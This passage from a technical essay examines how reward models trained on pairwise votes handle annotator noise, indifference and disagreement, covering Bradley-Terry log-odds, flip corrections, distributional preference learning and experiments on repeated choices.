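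But exact opposites are a special case. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, studied populations made up of two types, each following its own Bradley-Terry model. They proved that votes on every pair of five or more items almost always determine both types' scores and each type's share of the population. Counting the unknowns makes this plausible. Five items give ten choice rates for nine unknowns: four score gaps for each type and one type's share. Four items give only six choice rates for seven unknowns.

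A population picked at random has zero probability of being one of the exceptions, which include exact opposites in equal numbers. But the company could rely on this only if it knew that there are exactly two types, that their noise is logistic, and what the exact choice rates are. Two groups of nearly equal size with nearly opposite preferences would still produce votes close to 50 percent on every pair, and the company would need an enormous number of votes to distinguish them from indifferent people.

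### Three options instead of two

Chidambaram and colleagues propose that each person choose the best of three answers. They call these choices "ternary preferences", where "ternary" refers to the three options, not to ties. They use a 2012 theorem by the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues to show that one such choice per person can identify the whole distribution of weights in the population.

An example shows why a third option helps. Of three otherwise identical answers, only A has worked figures. Half the population scores figures at +2 and half at −2. About 79 percent of the people who like figures choose A, as do 6 percent of those who dislike them, so A gets 43 percent overall. If everyone were indifferent, A would get 33 percent. If A is instead the only answer without figures, it again gets 43 percent. A mild liking for figures shared by everyone could explain the first result but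 not the second, because it would push A below a third when only A lacks figures.

More generally, two-option votes reveal the average weight, the average cube of the weights and the averages of the other odd powers, but the symmetry of the logistic curve cancels the even powers. These include the average square, which is needed to measure how widely tastes vary. The formula for three options lacks this symmetry, so the choice rates contain information about the average of every power, and under mild conditions these averages determine the distribution of weights.

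The theorem requires that features vary enough between answers and that people's tastes be independent of which answers they see. That independence could fail if people with different tastes write prompts about different things. The theorem also relies heavily on the logistic formula, under which an indifferent person chooses each of three options a third of the time. If people instead first flipped a coin between "figures" and "no figures", they would choose the odd one out half the time without caring about figures, and the company would mistake them for two camps.

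Many two-option choices from each person would also work, since a researcher could then solve for each person's weights separately. But each person would have to make at least as many different comparisons as the reward model has features, and a realistic model has a great many.

Chidambaram and colleagues also developed EM-DPO, a way to train on data from mixed populations. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. EM-DPO starts with several copies of the language model, one for each assumed group of annotators. It estimates how likely each annotator is to belong to each group from how well each copy predicts her choices. It then retrains every copy, giving more weight to annotators who probably belong to its group, and repeats the two steps. Another algorithm combines the copies into one model that limits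 how much the worst-served group loses.

One experiment tested three-option choices on simulated people with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each person made a single choice. With three options, EM-DPO predicted the preferences of both opposed groups correctly 58 percent of the time, compared with 52 and 55 percent with two options. For the remaining group, accuracy was slightly lower with three options, at 63 percent against 65. Training with known group labels raised accuracy to between 71 and 77 percent. The third option therefore helped slightly where the theory predicts, though part of the gain may come from the extra information in any choice among three.

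### Why votes do not give the average

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that anonymous votes are not enough to determine which answer people value more on average. They also argue that the average reward is the natural target for a single model, so the result matters even to a company that can release only one model and might not care who wants what.

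In one of their examples, 90 percent of people value answer B 0.5 more than answer A, while the other 10 percent find B offensive and value it 10.5 less than A. B wins 56 percent of the votes, but A is better on average by 0.6 because the minority's loss outweighs the majority's gain. If everyone instead preferred B by about 0.24, B would win the same 56 percent and also be better on average.

The general proof works by adding indifferent people to a population. If all the reward gaps in any population are multiplied by 100, and indifferent people are added until the original population makes up 1 percent of the total, the average gap is unchanged but 99 percent of the votes are now coin flips. Larger multipliers, with correspondingly more indifferent people, bring the votes as close to 50–50 as one likes, regardless of which answer is better on average. No fixed number of votes can therefore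 guarantee a better-than-chance ranking.

The scale problem also affects the average, because the model gives everyone's noise the same scale. An annotator with half the usual noise would count twice as much, even if her preferences were no stronger than anyone else's.

Knowing which votes come from the same person helps. If each vote comes paired with another by the same annotator, Shirali and colleagues can estimate how much reward gaps vary between people and use that estimate to correct DPO approximately. If the company can get a vote from every type of person on every comparison, it can do better by keeping only the unanimous results. The odds that all types choose A rather than all choosing B are the product of each type's odds, so the logarithm of that product is the sum of their reward gaps, and dividing by the number of types gives the average.

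This wastes a lot of data, but Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method of this direct kind that reliably finds the best policy must discard the comparisons on which types disagree. They tested this approach on chatbot answers with three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Anonymous votes can mislead badly in principle, but here an ordinary reward model did fairly well, ranking answers in line with the true average in 89.6 percent of test cases. Training on unanimous results raised this to 93.9 percent.

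Asking each person to repeat comparisons is another way to recover average utility. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, assume logistic noise of a known scale and utilities between 0 and 1, which rules out tiny minorities with enormous stakes. They prove that the number of repeats needed from each person grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two options. If the gap is ten times smaller, each person needs only a fixed number of extra repeats, although the method may need about a hundred times as many people. Large datasets usually have too few repeats even for this. LM Arena, a website where the public compares language models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in its January 2024 data, an average of fewer than three per user, and a user's votes may not repeat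 the same comparison.

### What the votes do contain

Pooled votes show how often people choose one answer over another. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) call the full set of these choice rates, for every prompt and pair of answers, the conditional preference distribution. These rates are enough for a company that only wants to predict the next anonymous vote.

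A Bradley-Terry model may not preserve even the choice rates, because it can match them only if one set of scores reproduces them all. When no such set exists, Pukdee and colleagues show that training finds the Bradley-Terry model whose predictions come closest to the real choice rates, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data.

Even the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model can predict pooled votes poorly. Suppose a third of annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then choose A over B, two thirds B over C, and two thirds C over A. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. If each pair appears equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair, although no annotator is indifferent between any two answers.

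## What reward-model training does with variable labels

Reward-model training converts the share of votes for an answer into a reward gap. It uses only the share, so the gap is the same regardless of why people voted as they did.

Suppose a share p of annotators choose answer A over answer B. Let g be the reward gap between them and σ(g) the probability of a vote for A that the Bradley-Terry formula assigns to this gap. Training minimises a loss, a number that is large when the model predicts votes badly:

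L(g) = −p ln σ(g) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(g))

A model that gives A a 90 percent chance incurs a loss of 0.11 for each vote for A and 2.30 for each vote for B. The slope of the loss is σ(g) − p. If the model predicts fewer votes for A than A received, the slope is negative and training widens the gap. If it predicts too many, training narrows the gap. The loss is lowest where σ(g) = p, which means that

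g = ln(p / (1 − p))

This is the log-odds of the vote. For an even split it is zero, whether the annotators are indifferent, guessing or divided.

### From the reward gap to the model's answers

Policy training then raises the language model's expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. The penalty is usually the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, multiplied by a strength β. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) explains that the best policy under this objective makes each answer's new probability proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/β). This policy therefore multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by e^(g/β).

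If the reward gap between two answers is zero, training doesn't change the odds of the model writing one rather than the other. So if the annotators split evenly because none of them could check the mortgage figures, the model will keep writing the wrong figures as often as before.

Uneven votes cause a subtler problem. Suppose one answer in a pair contains a serious error. Ten percent of annotators spot it and vote for the correct answer, and the other 90 percent guess. This example follows the annotator model in *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), in which people judge some comparisons carefully and flip a coin on the rest. Half of the guesses are right, so the correct answer gets 10 + 45 = 55 percent of the votes. In another pair, both answers are correct, but 75 percent of annotators prefer one answer's style.

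The table shows the results with β = 0.1. In its last row, the answer with the nicer style also contains the error. The 10 percent who notice the error vote against that answer, while three quarters of the rest vote for it because of its style.

| Comparison | Vote for the first answer | Reward gap | Policy training multiplies its odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer against one with a serious error | 55% | 0.20 | about 7 |
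| Nicer style against plainer style, both correct | 75% | 1.10 | about 59,000 |
| Nicer style with the error against plainer style without it | 67.5% | 0.73 | about 1,500 |

If the model started out equally likely to write either answer in a pair, after training it would still write the one with the serious error 12 percent of the time. When the answers differ in style, it would almost never write the plainer one. If the more stylish answer is wrong, training strongly favours it, even though every annotator might have put correctness first if they had seen the error.

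Annotators can judge tone at a glance, but checking a drug dose or a contract clause takes training and time, so their labels are noisier on some subjects than on others. As a result, the reward model gives too little weight to whatever annotators find hard to judge. Developers could make up for noise that was equal in every comparison by lowering β, but no single value of β corrects for noise that varies by subject.

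Sun and colleagues argue that the size of a reward gap matters little, because an optimiser can find the best answer as long as the reward model ranks answers correctly. This argument is reasonable for the first row of the table, where the correct answer ranks higher, but not for the last row, where uneven noise has reversed the ranking.

### One vote for each pair

These calculations assume many votes on the same pair, but developers usually have only one. If that vote is for A, then p is 1 and the log-odds are infinite. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so a network that learned about each pair separately would keep widening the gap until training stopped, even if the annotator had chosen at random.

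The network prevents this by computing scores from the content of the answers, so votes on similar pairs affect the same score. Sun and colleagues contrast this with LM Arena, where 130 language models had met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each, which is enough to estimate a separate score for each model. Estimating separate scores for N answers requires at least on the order of N log N random comparisons, but a typical reward-model dataset has N/2, because each answer appears in only one comparison. The reward model therefore has to treat the problem as regression, predicting an answer's score from its features.

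In effect, p becomes the share of votes across all the comparisons that the network represents similarly. Suppose 1,000 pairs each compare correct mortgage figures with wrong ones, and each pair gets one vote. If 550 of those votes go to the correct figures, the gap for every pair will be close to 0.20.

A gap of zero can also arise because the network misses cues in the prompts. Suppose all annotators agree that nervous buyers need short answers and confident buyers need worked figures. If the network cannot tell the two kinds of buyer apart, half the votes in comparisons it treats as similar will favour short answers. The gap will then be zero even though no annotator guessed, was indifferent or disagreed with the others.

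A large network may also memorise individual votes. Raheja and Pochhi write that DPO, which trains a language model directly on comparisons, has this weakness because it overfits when preferences look deterministic, as they always do with one vote per pair. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces DPO's logarithmic loss with (g − 1)², where g is now the gap implied by the language model's own probabilities. The best gap after a single vote for A is then 1 instead of infinity. With a vote share of p, the best gap is 2p − 1, which is 0.1 for a 55 percent vote and 0.5 for a 75 percent vote. IPO limits the damage from memorised votes, but an even split still produces a gap of zero, and the nicer style still gets five times the gap of the serious error.

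### What accuracy conceals

Developers usually check a reward model by counting how often it gives the higher score to the answer that annotators chose. This measure, accuracy, falls little even when many training labels are wrong. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in some of the pairs in four public datasets, then trained four reward models on each dataset. With 30 percent of the labels swapped, 13 of the 16 models kept more than 90 percent of their peak accuracy. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that, for reward models trained on graded judgements, randomly corrupting 25 percent of the labels lowered average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, only from 84.3 to 80.4 percent.

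The log-odds formula explains why. If noise reverses a share ε of votes at random, a vote share of p becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)p. With 30 percent reversed, a 90 percent majority shrinks to 66 percent. The same answer still has the majority, so accuracy does not change, but the reward gap falls from 2.20 to 0.66. Shen and colleagues found that their models' predicted probabilities moved closer to 50 percent as they added noise.

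A reward model can also predict held-out comparisons accurately and still train a policy that fails badly. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained simulated robots to reach a target, feed a patient and scratch an itch. They generated preferences from a known reward and added several kinds of noise, including a 10 percent chance of a reversed label. Accuracy on held-out comparisons stayed high, and for two kinds of noise it was at least as high as without noise, but the robots' performance collapsed. One set of reward models with 99.5 percent accuracy produced worse behaviour than another with 98.5 percent. The learned rewards were close to the true ones in situations like those in the training data, but optimising them led the robots into situations where the learned rewards were wrong. Language models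 may not fail as badly as small simulated robots, or may fail worse, but the experiment shows that accuracy on held-out comparisons is weak evidence that noise has done no damage.

### Correcting for flipped labels

If developers know how often annotators err, they can build the error rate into the loss. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) did this in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, where they trained agents to play video games from people's comparisons of short clips. They assumed that annotators answered at random 10 percent of the time, so they replaced σ(g) in the loss with 0.9σ(g) + 0.05. A random answer is right half the time, so this is the same as assuming that 5 percent of labels are flipped.

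For a general flip rate ε, the chance of a recorded vote for A is

(1 − ε)σ(g) + ε(1 − σ(g))

If random flips reverse each label with probability ε, a vote share of p implies σ(g) = (p − ε) / (1 − 2ε), where g is the reward difference between the two responses. This correction makes majorities larger because it assumes random flips had made them smaller.

Another approach keeps the ordinary prediction and corrects the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version for DPO. If L(A) is the loss when a vote for A is taken at face value, and L(B) the loss if the vote had been for B, the corrected loss for a recorded vote for A is

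[(1 − ε)L(A) − εL(B)] / (1 − 2ε)

This correction subtracts the expected contribution of flipped votes, so the loss equals, on average, the loss from clean votes. It gives the same gap as the previous formula. At a flip rate of one half, the denominator is zero because the votes contain no information.

Label smoothing looks similar but has the opposite effect. Instead of training the model to predict each vote with certainty, developers train it towards a probability of 1 − ε. This prevents infinite gaps and discourages memorisation, but it makes every majority look smaller. With ε at 10 percent, the gaps are:

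| Share of votes for A | 50% | 55% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0 | 0.20 | 1.10 | no limit |
| Label smoothing | 0 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 2.20 |
| Flip correction | 0 | 0.25 | 1.47 | no limit |

All three leave an even split at zero. They also cannot fix the imbalance between style and correctness with a single flip rate. In the pair with the serious error, 90 percent of annotators guess, which amounts to a flip rate of 45 percent. Using that rate for this pair gives (0.55 − 0.45) / 0.10 = 1, which correctly implies that everyone who judged carefully preferred the correct answer. Using it for the style pair gives (0.75 − 0.45) / 0.10 = 3, which is impossible for a probability.

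Ibarz and colleagues let annotators say that two clips were equally good, but they recorded this answer as half a vote for each clip. Two such answers therefore add the same amount to the loss as two annotators who disagree. Models with a separate tie outcome can distinguish these cases.

### When every example has its own noise

The obvious remedy is to give each example its own flip rate, which researchers call instance-dependent noise. But the rates are unknown, and they generally cannot be inferred from noisy labels alone.

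Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, therefore add a small set of labels that they assume to be clean, which a company could get from experts or by asking several people. Their method works with good-or-bad ratings of single answers instead of comparisons. It has four steps:

1. A network estimates two rates for each answer: how often people would rate it bad if it is really good, and how often they would rate it good if it is really bad.
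2. The method uses these rates to turn each noisy rating into an estimate of the clean one.
3. It adjusts the network until the estimated ratings, paired with the text of the answers, resemble the clean examples as closely as possible.
4. It trains the reward model with a corrected loss, using each answer's own rates.

To test this, they took three datasets, kept 5 percent of the training labels clean, and flipped others at rates that varied by answer. They measured R², the share of variation in clean test labels that the rewards explained. On HelpSteer, a set of human ratings of helpfulness, ordinary training scored −0.19, worse than always predicting the average. Correcting with one flip rate for all answers raised R² to 0.10, and using a separate rate for each answer raised it to 0.34. On the two other datasets, the full method raised R² from 0.38 to 0.48 and from 0.65 to 0.80.

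This is good evidence that uneven noise needs an uneven correction, but every unusual label in these tests was an error the researchers had introduced. Unusual votes from real people may not be errors. In the researchers' own example, one reply to a troubled user offers practical help and the other offers empathy. Pan and colleagues accept that both replies are appropriate and that neither quality is always more important, yet they treat practical help as the true preference and votes for empathy as noise.

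Clean labels solve the problem when an expert can establish the answer. A mortgage adviser could label a few hundred pairs with wrong figures, and the method could learn from those labels that annotators mostly guess on such pairs. But when two camps disagree about tone, the expert's label only shows which camp the expert belongs to, and the correction removes the other camp's preferences from the data.

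### How noisy the public datasets are

An earlier paper from the same group put numbers on the noise in public datasets. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a program that searches for mislabelled data, on five of them:

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SHP (replies on Reddit) | People | 47.8% |
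| HH-RLHF (chatbot answers, judged for helpfulness or harmlessness) | People | 39.0% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1.4% |

Cleanlab uses a classifier to predict each label from the other examples, and flags a label when the classifier confidently predicts a different one. A flagged label is therefore unusual for text of its kind. It may be a slip, a minority view that the annotator firmly holds, or a forced choice between two answers she found tied. Cleanlab cannot distinguish these cases because it has only one label per example. It can even flag the labels of the few annotators who checked an answer's worked figures and found them wrong, if most annotators were impressed by the figures and missed the errors.

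The two highest estimates are for HH-RLHF and SHP, which consist of comparisons, but the method evaluates single answers. The researchers do not explain in the implementation appendix how they converted the comparisons. If they labelled each chosen answer good and each rejected answer bad, an excellent answer that lost to a slightly better one would be labelled bad. A classifier that is not given the better answer would often predict a different label, which could explain why these two estimates are so much higher than the others.

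Other results also suggest that 39 percent is not a rate of random flips. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) trained a reward model on HH-RLHF's helpfulness comparisons, and it correctly predicted 72.6 percent of the votes in the test set. If random flips had reversed 39 percent of those votes, even a model that predicted everyone's true preference would have matched only 61 percent of them.

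Shen and colleagues found signs of noise in HH-RLHF. When they swapped labels, predictions moved more quickly to 50 percent than they did for most other datasets, and they suggest that HH-RLHF's labels were noisier to begin with. But they also found that the two answers in a pair are often much more alike in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback. Annotators may have found many pairs nearly or exactly tied, which would have the same effect on the predictions.

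The distinction matters because data-cleaning methods rely on these estimates. Pan and colleagues propose removing a share of the training data equal to the estimated noise, choosing the examples whose labels clash most with those of similar text. This improved results on the three datasets with low estimates, after they had artificially flipped some of the labels. They did not test the method on HH-RLHF, where it would remove two in five examples, possibly including most of the labels given by a consistent minority.

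### Keeping the disagreement in the reward

Other researchers try to represent the variation instead of removing it. Siththaranjan and colleagues define hidden context as anything that affects a vote but is not part of the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is, how she understood the instructions, and momentary noise in her choice. They prove that ordinary training combines votes across hidden contexts using a voting rule called the Borda count.

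The trained reward model ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average share of the vote against all the other answers. When training ends, the slope of the loss is zero, so the differences between predicted and actual vote shares add up to zero over each answer's comparisons. Each answer's predicted wins therefore equal its actual wins. Since a higher score means more predicted wins, the answers with more actual wins have higher scores. The proof assumes that every pair appears equally often and that the model can give any answer any score.

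The Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B. A wins 60 percent of comparisons against each rival, while B wins 40 percent against A and 100 percent against C, an average of 70 percent, so the reward model gives B the highest score. If C were not in the data, A would come first. An answer's score therefore depends partly on which other answers are in the data.

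The rule also rewards strategic voting. If A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 40 percent and A would win. An annotator who wants to influence the model therefore has a reason to misreport her preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, the model outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s for each answer, and the chance of a vote for A is

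Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. Another version outputs a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. Both learn from the same single votes as an ordinary reward model.

Votes on one pair cannot determine the spread, since an even split only implies equal means. Comparisons with other answers help to estimate it. Suppose A and B split the vote evenly, and C's mean score is 1 higher, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If A's standard deviation is also 0.5, C should beat A 92 percent of the time. If A's standard deviation is 2, C should win only 69 percent of the time. A model trained on many such comparisons can therefore distinguish evenly split pairs with different spreads, provided that the assumed shape of the distributions is right.

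HH-RLHF was a natural test because its annotators judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The researchers trained the model on the mixture without labeling which standard applied to each comparison. They then calculated the share of variation in scores that came from differences between answers, with the rest due to hidden context. In the version with means and standard deviations, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the mixture. The lower share for the mixture showed that the method had detected the conflict between the two standards.

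It also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving a harmful answer that a helpfulness judge might like. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25 percent of these prompts. When the researchers scored each answer by the bottom 1 percent of its distribution, so that it had to be acceptable by both standards, the rate fell to 13 percent in the better version. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent.

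However, the spread does not show whether people disagree or make mistakes, because hidden context includes both. An answer with hard-to-check figures may have as wide a distribution as one that divides people into two camps. Caution is reasonable in both cases, but the remedies differ. The researchers recommend that people read the answers with the widest distributions, which is probably the best way to tell disagreement from error.

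Later methods handle disagreement differently. EM-DPO sorts annotators into groups, which requires knowing who cast which votes. Nash learning from human feedback, which Raheja and Pochhi include in their survey, uses no scores and instead looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the votes against those of any other policy. It can therefore handle cyclic majorities, which no set of scores can reproduce. But it still works from vote shares, so it treats a 55 percent majority the same way whether the other 45 percent disagreed or guessed.

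### When 55 percent is the right thing to learn

A weak majority may be what a reward model should learn, rather than a defect to correct. Liu and colleagues point out that a comparison of two answers usually has no true label, since annotators may legitimately want different things. They interpret the probability of a vote for A as the share of the population that prefers A. On this view, a model that predicts 55 percent has learned how people's preferences are split, and correcting the prediction to 100 percent would introduce an error.

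Ordinary training also has a mathematical defence. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks answers by their average value to annotators if the variation around that average is independent from answer to answer and has the same distribution for each. That distribution can be bell-shaped or uniform, for example. A 55 percent majority then correctly indicates that an answer is slightly better, and a 75 percent majority that it is clearly better.

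This condition may be roughly true for a single kind of judgement, such as which of two summaries reads better, made by people who all take similar care. It fails when annotators can judge style but not arithmetic, or when a minority has far more at stake than the majority. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, college applicants from well-off families outvote poorer applicants on whether a chatbot should mention grants.

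Even where 55 percent is the right figure, policy training may not preserve it. With β = 1, the multiplier e^g equals p/(1 − p), so a model that began with even odds would write the preferred answer 55 percent of the time, matching the population. With β = 0.1, it would do so 88 percent of the time, and a 75 percent preference would become a near certainty. A company that wants its model to reflect a divided public therefore needs a strong penalty as well as an accurate reward model. For the pair with the serious error, however, the same penalty would make the model give the wrong answer 45 percent of the time, because annotators who were guessing chose it that often.

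## Asking the same person again

If an annotator chooses answer A to a mortgage question in the morning and answer B in the afternoon, a lasting preference cannot explain both choices. Repeating questions to the same person therefore shows how much people waver. Subtracting this wavering from the total disagreement leaves the stable differences between people.

Asking someone again does not by itself show why their choices vary. An indifferent annotator who flips a coin and an annotator who guesses both contradict themselves half the time. Consistent choices can also mislead, because an indifferent annotator who always takes the shorter answer seems to have a firm preference for it.

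### Estimating errors from two answers

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum's true-and-error model uses repeats to estimate how often people err. In its simplest form, each person truly prefers A or B throughout a session, and on each occasion she reports the wrong one with probability e, which is below one half. She contradicts herself if she errs in exactly one of two answers:

chance of a contradiction = 2e(1 − e)

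If 32 percent of people contradict themselves, e is 20 percent. If A also gets 62 percent of the votes, the share of people who truly prefer A is (0.62 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.40), or 70 percent. The correction for flipped labels in reward-model training uses the same calculation, and repeats provide the error rate for it.

Researchers often use the model to check whether apparently irrational choices are only mistakes. Suppose everyone has a consistent ranking of three options, A, B and C, but chooses wrongly in 20 percent of comparisons. About 16 percent of people will then seem to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or the reverse, although nobody has cyclic preferences.

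This simple version does not allow for ties. Suppose 40 percent of annotators always prefer A, and the other 60 percent find the two answers tied and flip a coin each time. A gets 70 percent of the votes, and 30 percent of annotators contradict themselves. A researcher who applies the model will conclude that 82 percent prefer A, 18 percent prefer B, and everyone errs 18 percent of the time. The model fits the pairs of votes perfectly even though nobody prefers B.

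Asking a third time would reveal the mistake. The model predicts that 10.5 percent of people will choose B all three times, but only 7.5 percent of this population would. The researcher could then add to the model a group of people who choose at random, but that group would still mix people who are indifferent with people who are guessing.

### Switching with a warning

If people switch answers because of simple errors, they should switch less when they know a question is being repeated. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested this with 80 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. The students chose between lotteries that paid in tokens worth five cents each. In three questions, one lottery was at least as good as the other whatever happened. Three other questions had a clear favourite, and four were hard. In one hard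 question, the first lottery had a 75% chance of paying 38 tokens and otherwise paid 77, while the second was equally likely to pay 16 or 94.

Each of the ten questions first appeared three times without warning, scattered among the others. Later, the students answered seven of the questions three times in a row, and the experimenters told them about the repetition. Only one randomly selected round counted for payment, so students could not gain by collecting a balanced set of lotteries.

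When the repeated questions were scattered, 90 percent of students switched at least once, and 71 percent still did when the repeats were announced and came in a row. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because nearly all the switching was on the hard questions. Afterwards, the experimenters asked the students why they had switched. Two coders agreed on how to classify 52 of the students who had switched when the repeats came in a row. Of these, 41 had switched deliberately, six had changed their minds, one was indifferent, four gave no reason or denied switching, and none had made a mistake. Most of the deliberate switchers mentioned hedging, diversification or differences in risk.

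Students also switched when the stakes were larger or the choices did not involve lotteries. With stakes ten times higher, half of 26 students at the California Institute of Technology changed their answers when the same question was repeated in a row. Among 47 students who chose between earlier and later payments, 34 percent switched, as did 42 percent of 57 who chose how to divide money among themselves and two others.

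Agranov and Ortoleva describe a model in which hedging makes sense even when only one choice counts. A person has several ways of valuing money and judges each option by the one that makes it look worst. If one lottery is bad by the first way of valuing money and the other is bad by the second, a mixture may be acceptable by both. She then strictly prefers the mixture to either lottery, so she is not indifferent.

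Their case against error depends on their stated assumption that a person's impression of a lottery stays fixed when the same question comes up several times in a row. If that impression fluctuates between answers, an ordinary random utility model also predicts switching. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues make this point, and add that announcing the repeats may lead students to think the experimenters want them to vary their answers. The questionnaire is also weak evidence, since someone who switched on a whim may later describe the switching as a strategy.

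### How much switching is deliberate

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people mix their choices on purpose when an experiment draws attention to the possibility. They deny that deliberate mixing explains ordinary switching, where the repeated questions are scattered and unannounced.

Agranov and Ortoleva had argued that a question's difficulty predicted switching better than the difference in value between its two lotteries did. But the lotteries differed in expected value by at most 7.25 tokens in every hard question, and by at least 15 in every easy one, where there was a clear favourite. (Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give these differences in dollars, but they amount to about 36 and 75 cents.) With no questions in between, a regression could hardly separate the effect of difficulty from that of closeness in value. The Zurich experiment added 30 pairs of lotteries to fill the gap.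 On average, students contradicted themselves on 50 percent of the hard pairs, 16 percent of the new pairs and 1.5 percent of the easy ones.

In the same experiment's urn test, students picked a mix of the two lotteries in 945 cases, but the mix matched the proportions of their four earlier choices in only 15 percent of these. If they had made each earlier choice at random, with the odds of the urn they later picked, about 40 percent of cases would have matched. They would also have chosen the same lottery all four times in about 25 percent of cases, but they actually did so in 61 percent. In about half of the cases where a student's earlier choices had been inconsistent, she later picked an urn that guaranteed one lottery.

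The urns came after the repeated choices, so some students may have settled their preferences in the meantime. This could explain why a student who had wavered later picked a guaranteed lottery, but not why one who had been consistent picked a mixture.

People who wavered more also picked more mixed urns. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest that closeness to indifference causes both. To test its effect on deliberate mixing, they offered 225 people online a free coin flip as an alternative to choosing. In half of the questions, they halved every prize to bring the lotteries closer together in value. This raised the share of questions on which people took the coin flip from 4.7 to 5.5 percent, a small effect in the predicted direction. The Zurich students had picked mixed urns 25 percent of the time, so how much people seem to like mixing may depend heavily on who they are and how an experiment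 offers it.

### Reversals that fit a ranking with ties

Dohmen and Gerasimou tested whether indifference alone could explain why people switch. For each of their 15 menus of lotteries, they merged a person's five choices into one set. If someone chose lottery L three times and M twice, they treated both as acceptable to that person. They then checked whether one ranking, with ties allowed, could explain all 15 sets. If this person chose only L whenever a third lottery was also available, a tie between L and M could not explain their choices.

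Eighty people passed the check, 46 of them only because it allowed ties. The check is more informative than treating every reversal as indifference, but an occasional mistake can still create a false tie. Sixty-five of the 80 also met two conditions that random utility models imply, so their choices are consistent with both fluctuating preferences and a fixed ranking with ties.

The three teams disagree about why people switch answers. Agranov and Ortoleva reject indifference as the explanation because exact ties should be rare and their students switched often. Dohmen and Gerasimou find that ties can explain the reversals of a substantial minority. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that near-indifference combined with noise is enough to explain switching. Five repeats of a question are too few to distinguish an exact tie from a small utility gap.

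The dispute over deliberate mixing is easier to resolve, because the strongest evidence that people mix deliberately comes from people who knew they were answering the same question three times in a row. Annotators who see a comparison again days later, without warning, are more like the students in the scattered conditions. The urn test suggests that few of those students were mixing on purpose.

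### A slight improvement to one option

None of these experiments directly separates indifference from indecisiveness. The classic way to do so is the small-improvement test, which makes one option slightly better, for instance by correcting a spelling mistake in answer A. If an annotator values A and B equally and prefers the corrected answer, A+, to A, she must also prefer A+ to B. If she still cannot choose between A+ and B, she was undecided between A and B rather than indifferent.

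The improvement must be small, since a large enough one would settle the choice for an undecided person too. But noise can easily hide a small improvement. Suppose the correction is worth 0.1 and the annotator's noise is logistic with a scale of 1. If she is exactly indifferent between A and B, she will choose A+ over B 52.5 percent of the time, and a researcher would need more than 3,000 answers to reliably distinguish this from an even split.

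The problem remains even if the researcher checks that she notices the correction. Because A+ and A are almost identical, she can compare them easily, perhaps with a noise scale of only 0.05. She would then choose A+ over A 88 percent of the time but still split almost evenly between A+ and B. An undecided annotator could produce the same choice rates. The test is therefore decisive only if the annotator makes few errors or the researcher can estimate her errors separately.

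### From choice rates to motives

Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, give formal criteria for three possible reasons why a person's choices vary. The criteria use her chance of choosing each option from every possible menu:

- **Indifference.** She has a complete ranking, possibly with ties. She sometimes chooses an option if it is among the best available, and never otherwise.
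- **Indecisiveness.** Her ranking may leave some pairs unranked. She sometimes chooses an option if nothing available beats it, and never otherwise. Two options are tied only if they compare in the same way with every other option.
- **Experimentation.** She has a complete ranking but occasionally tries inferior options. Her most frequent choices are among the best available, and she never chooses a lower-ranked option more often than a higher-ranked one.

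One of their examples has the same structure as the small-improvement test. Applied to the mortgage answers, it compares two annotators whose choices differ in only one row:

| Answers available | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| A+ and B | Each half the time | Each half the time |
| A+ and A | Always A+ | Always A+ |
| A and B | Always B | Each half the time |
| All three | A+ or B, each half the time | A+ or B, each half the time |

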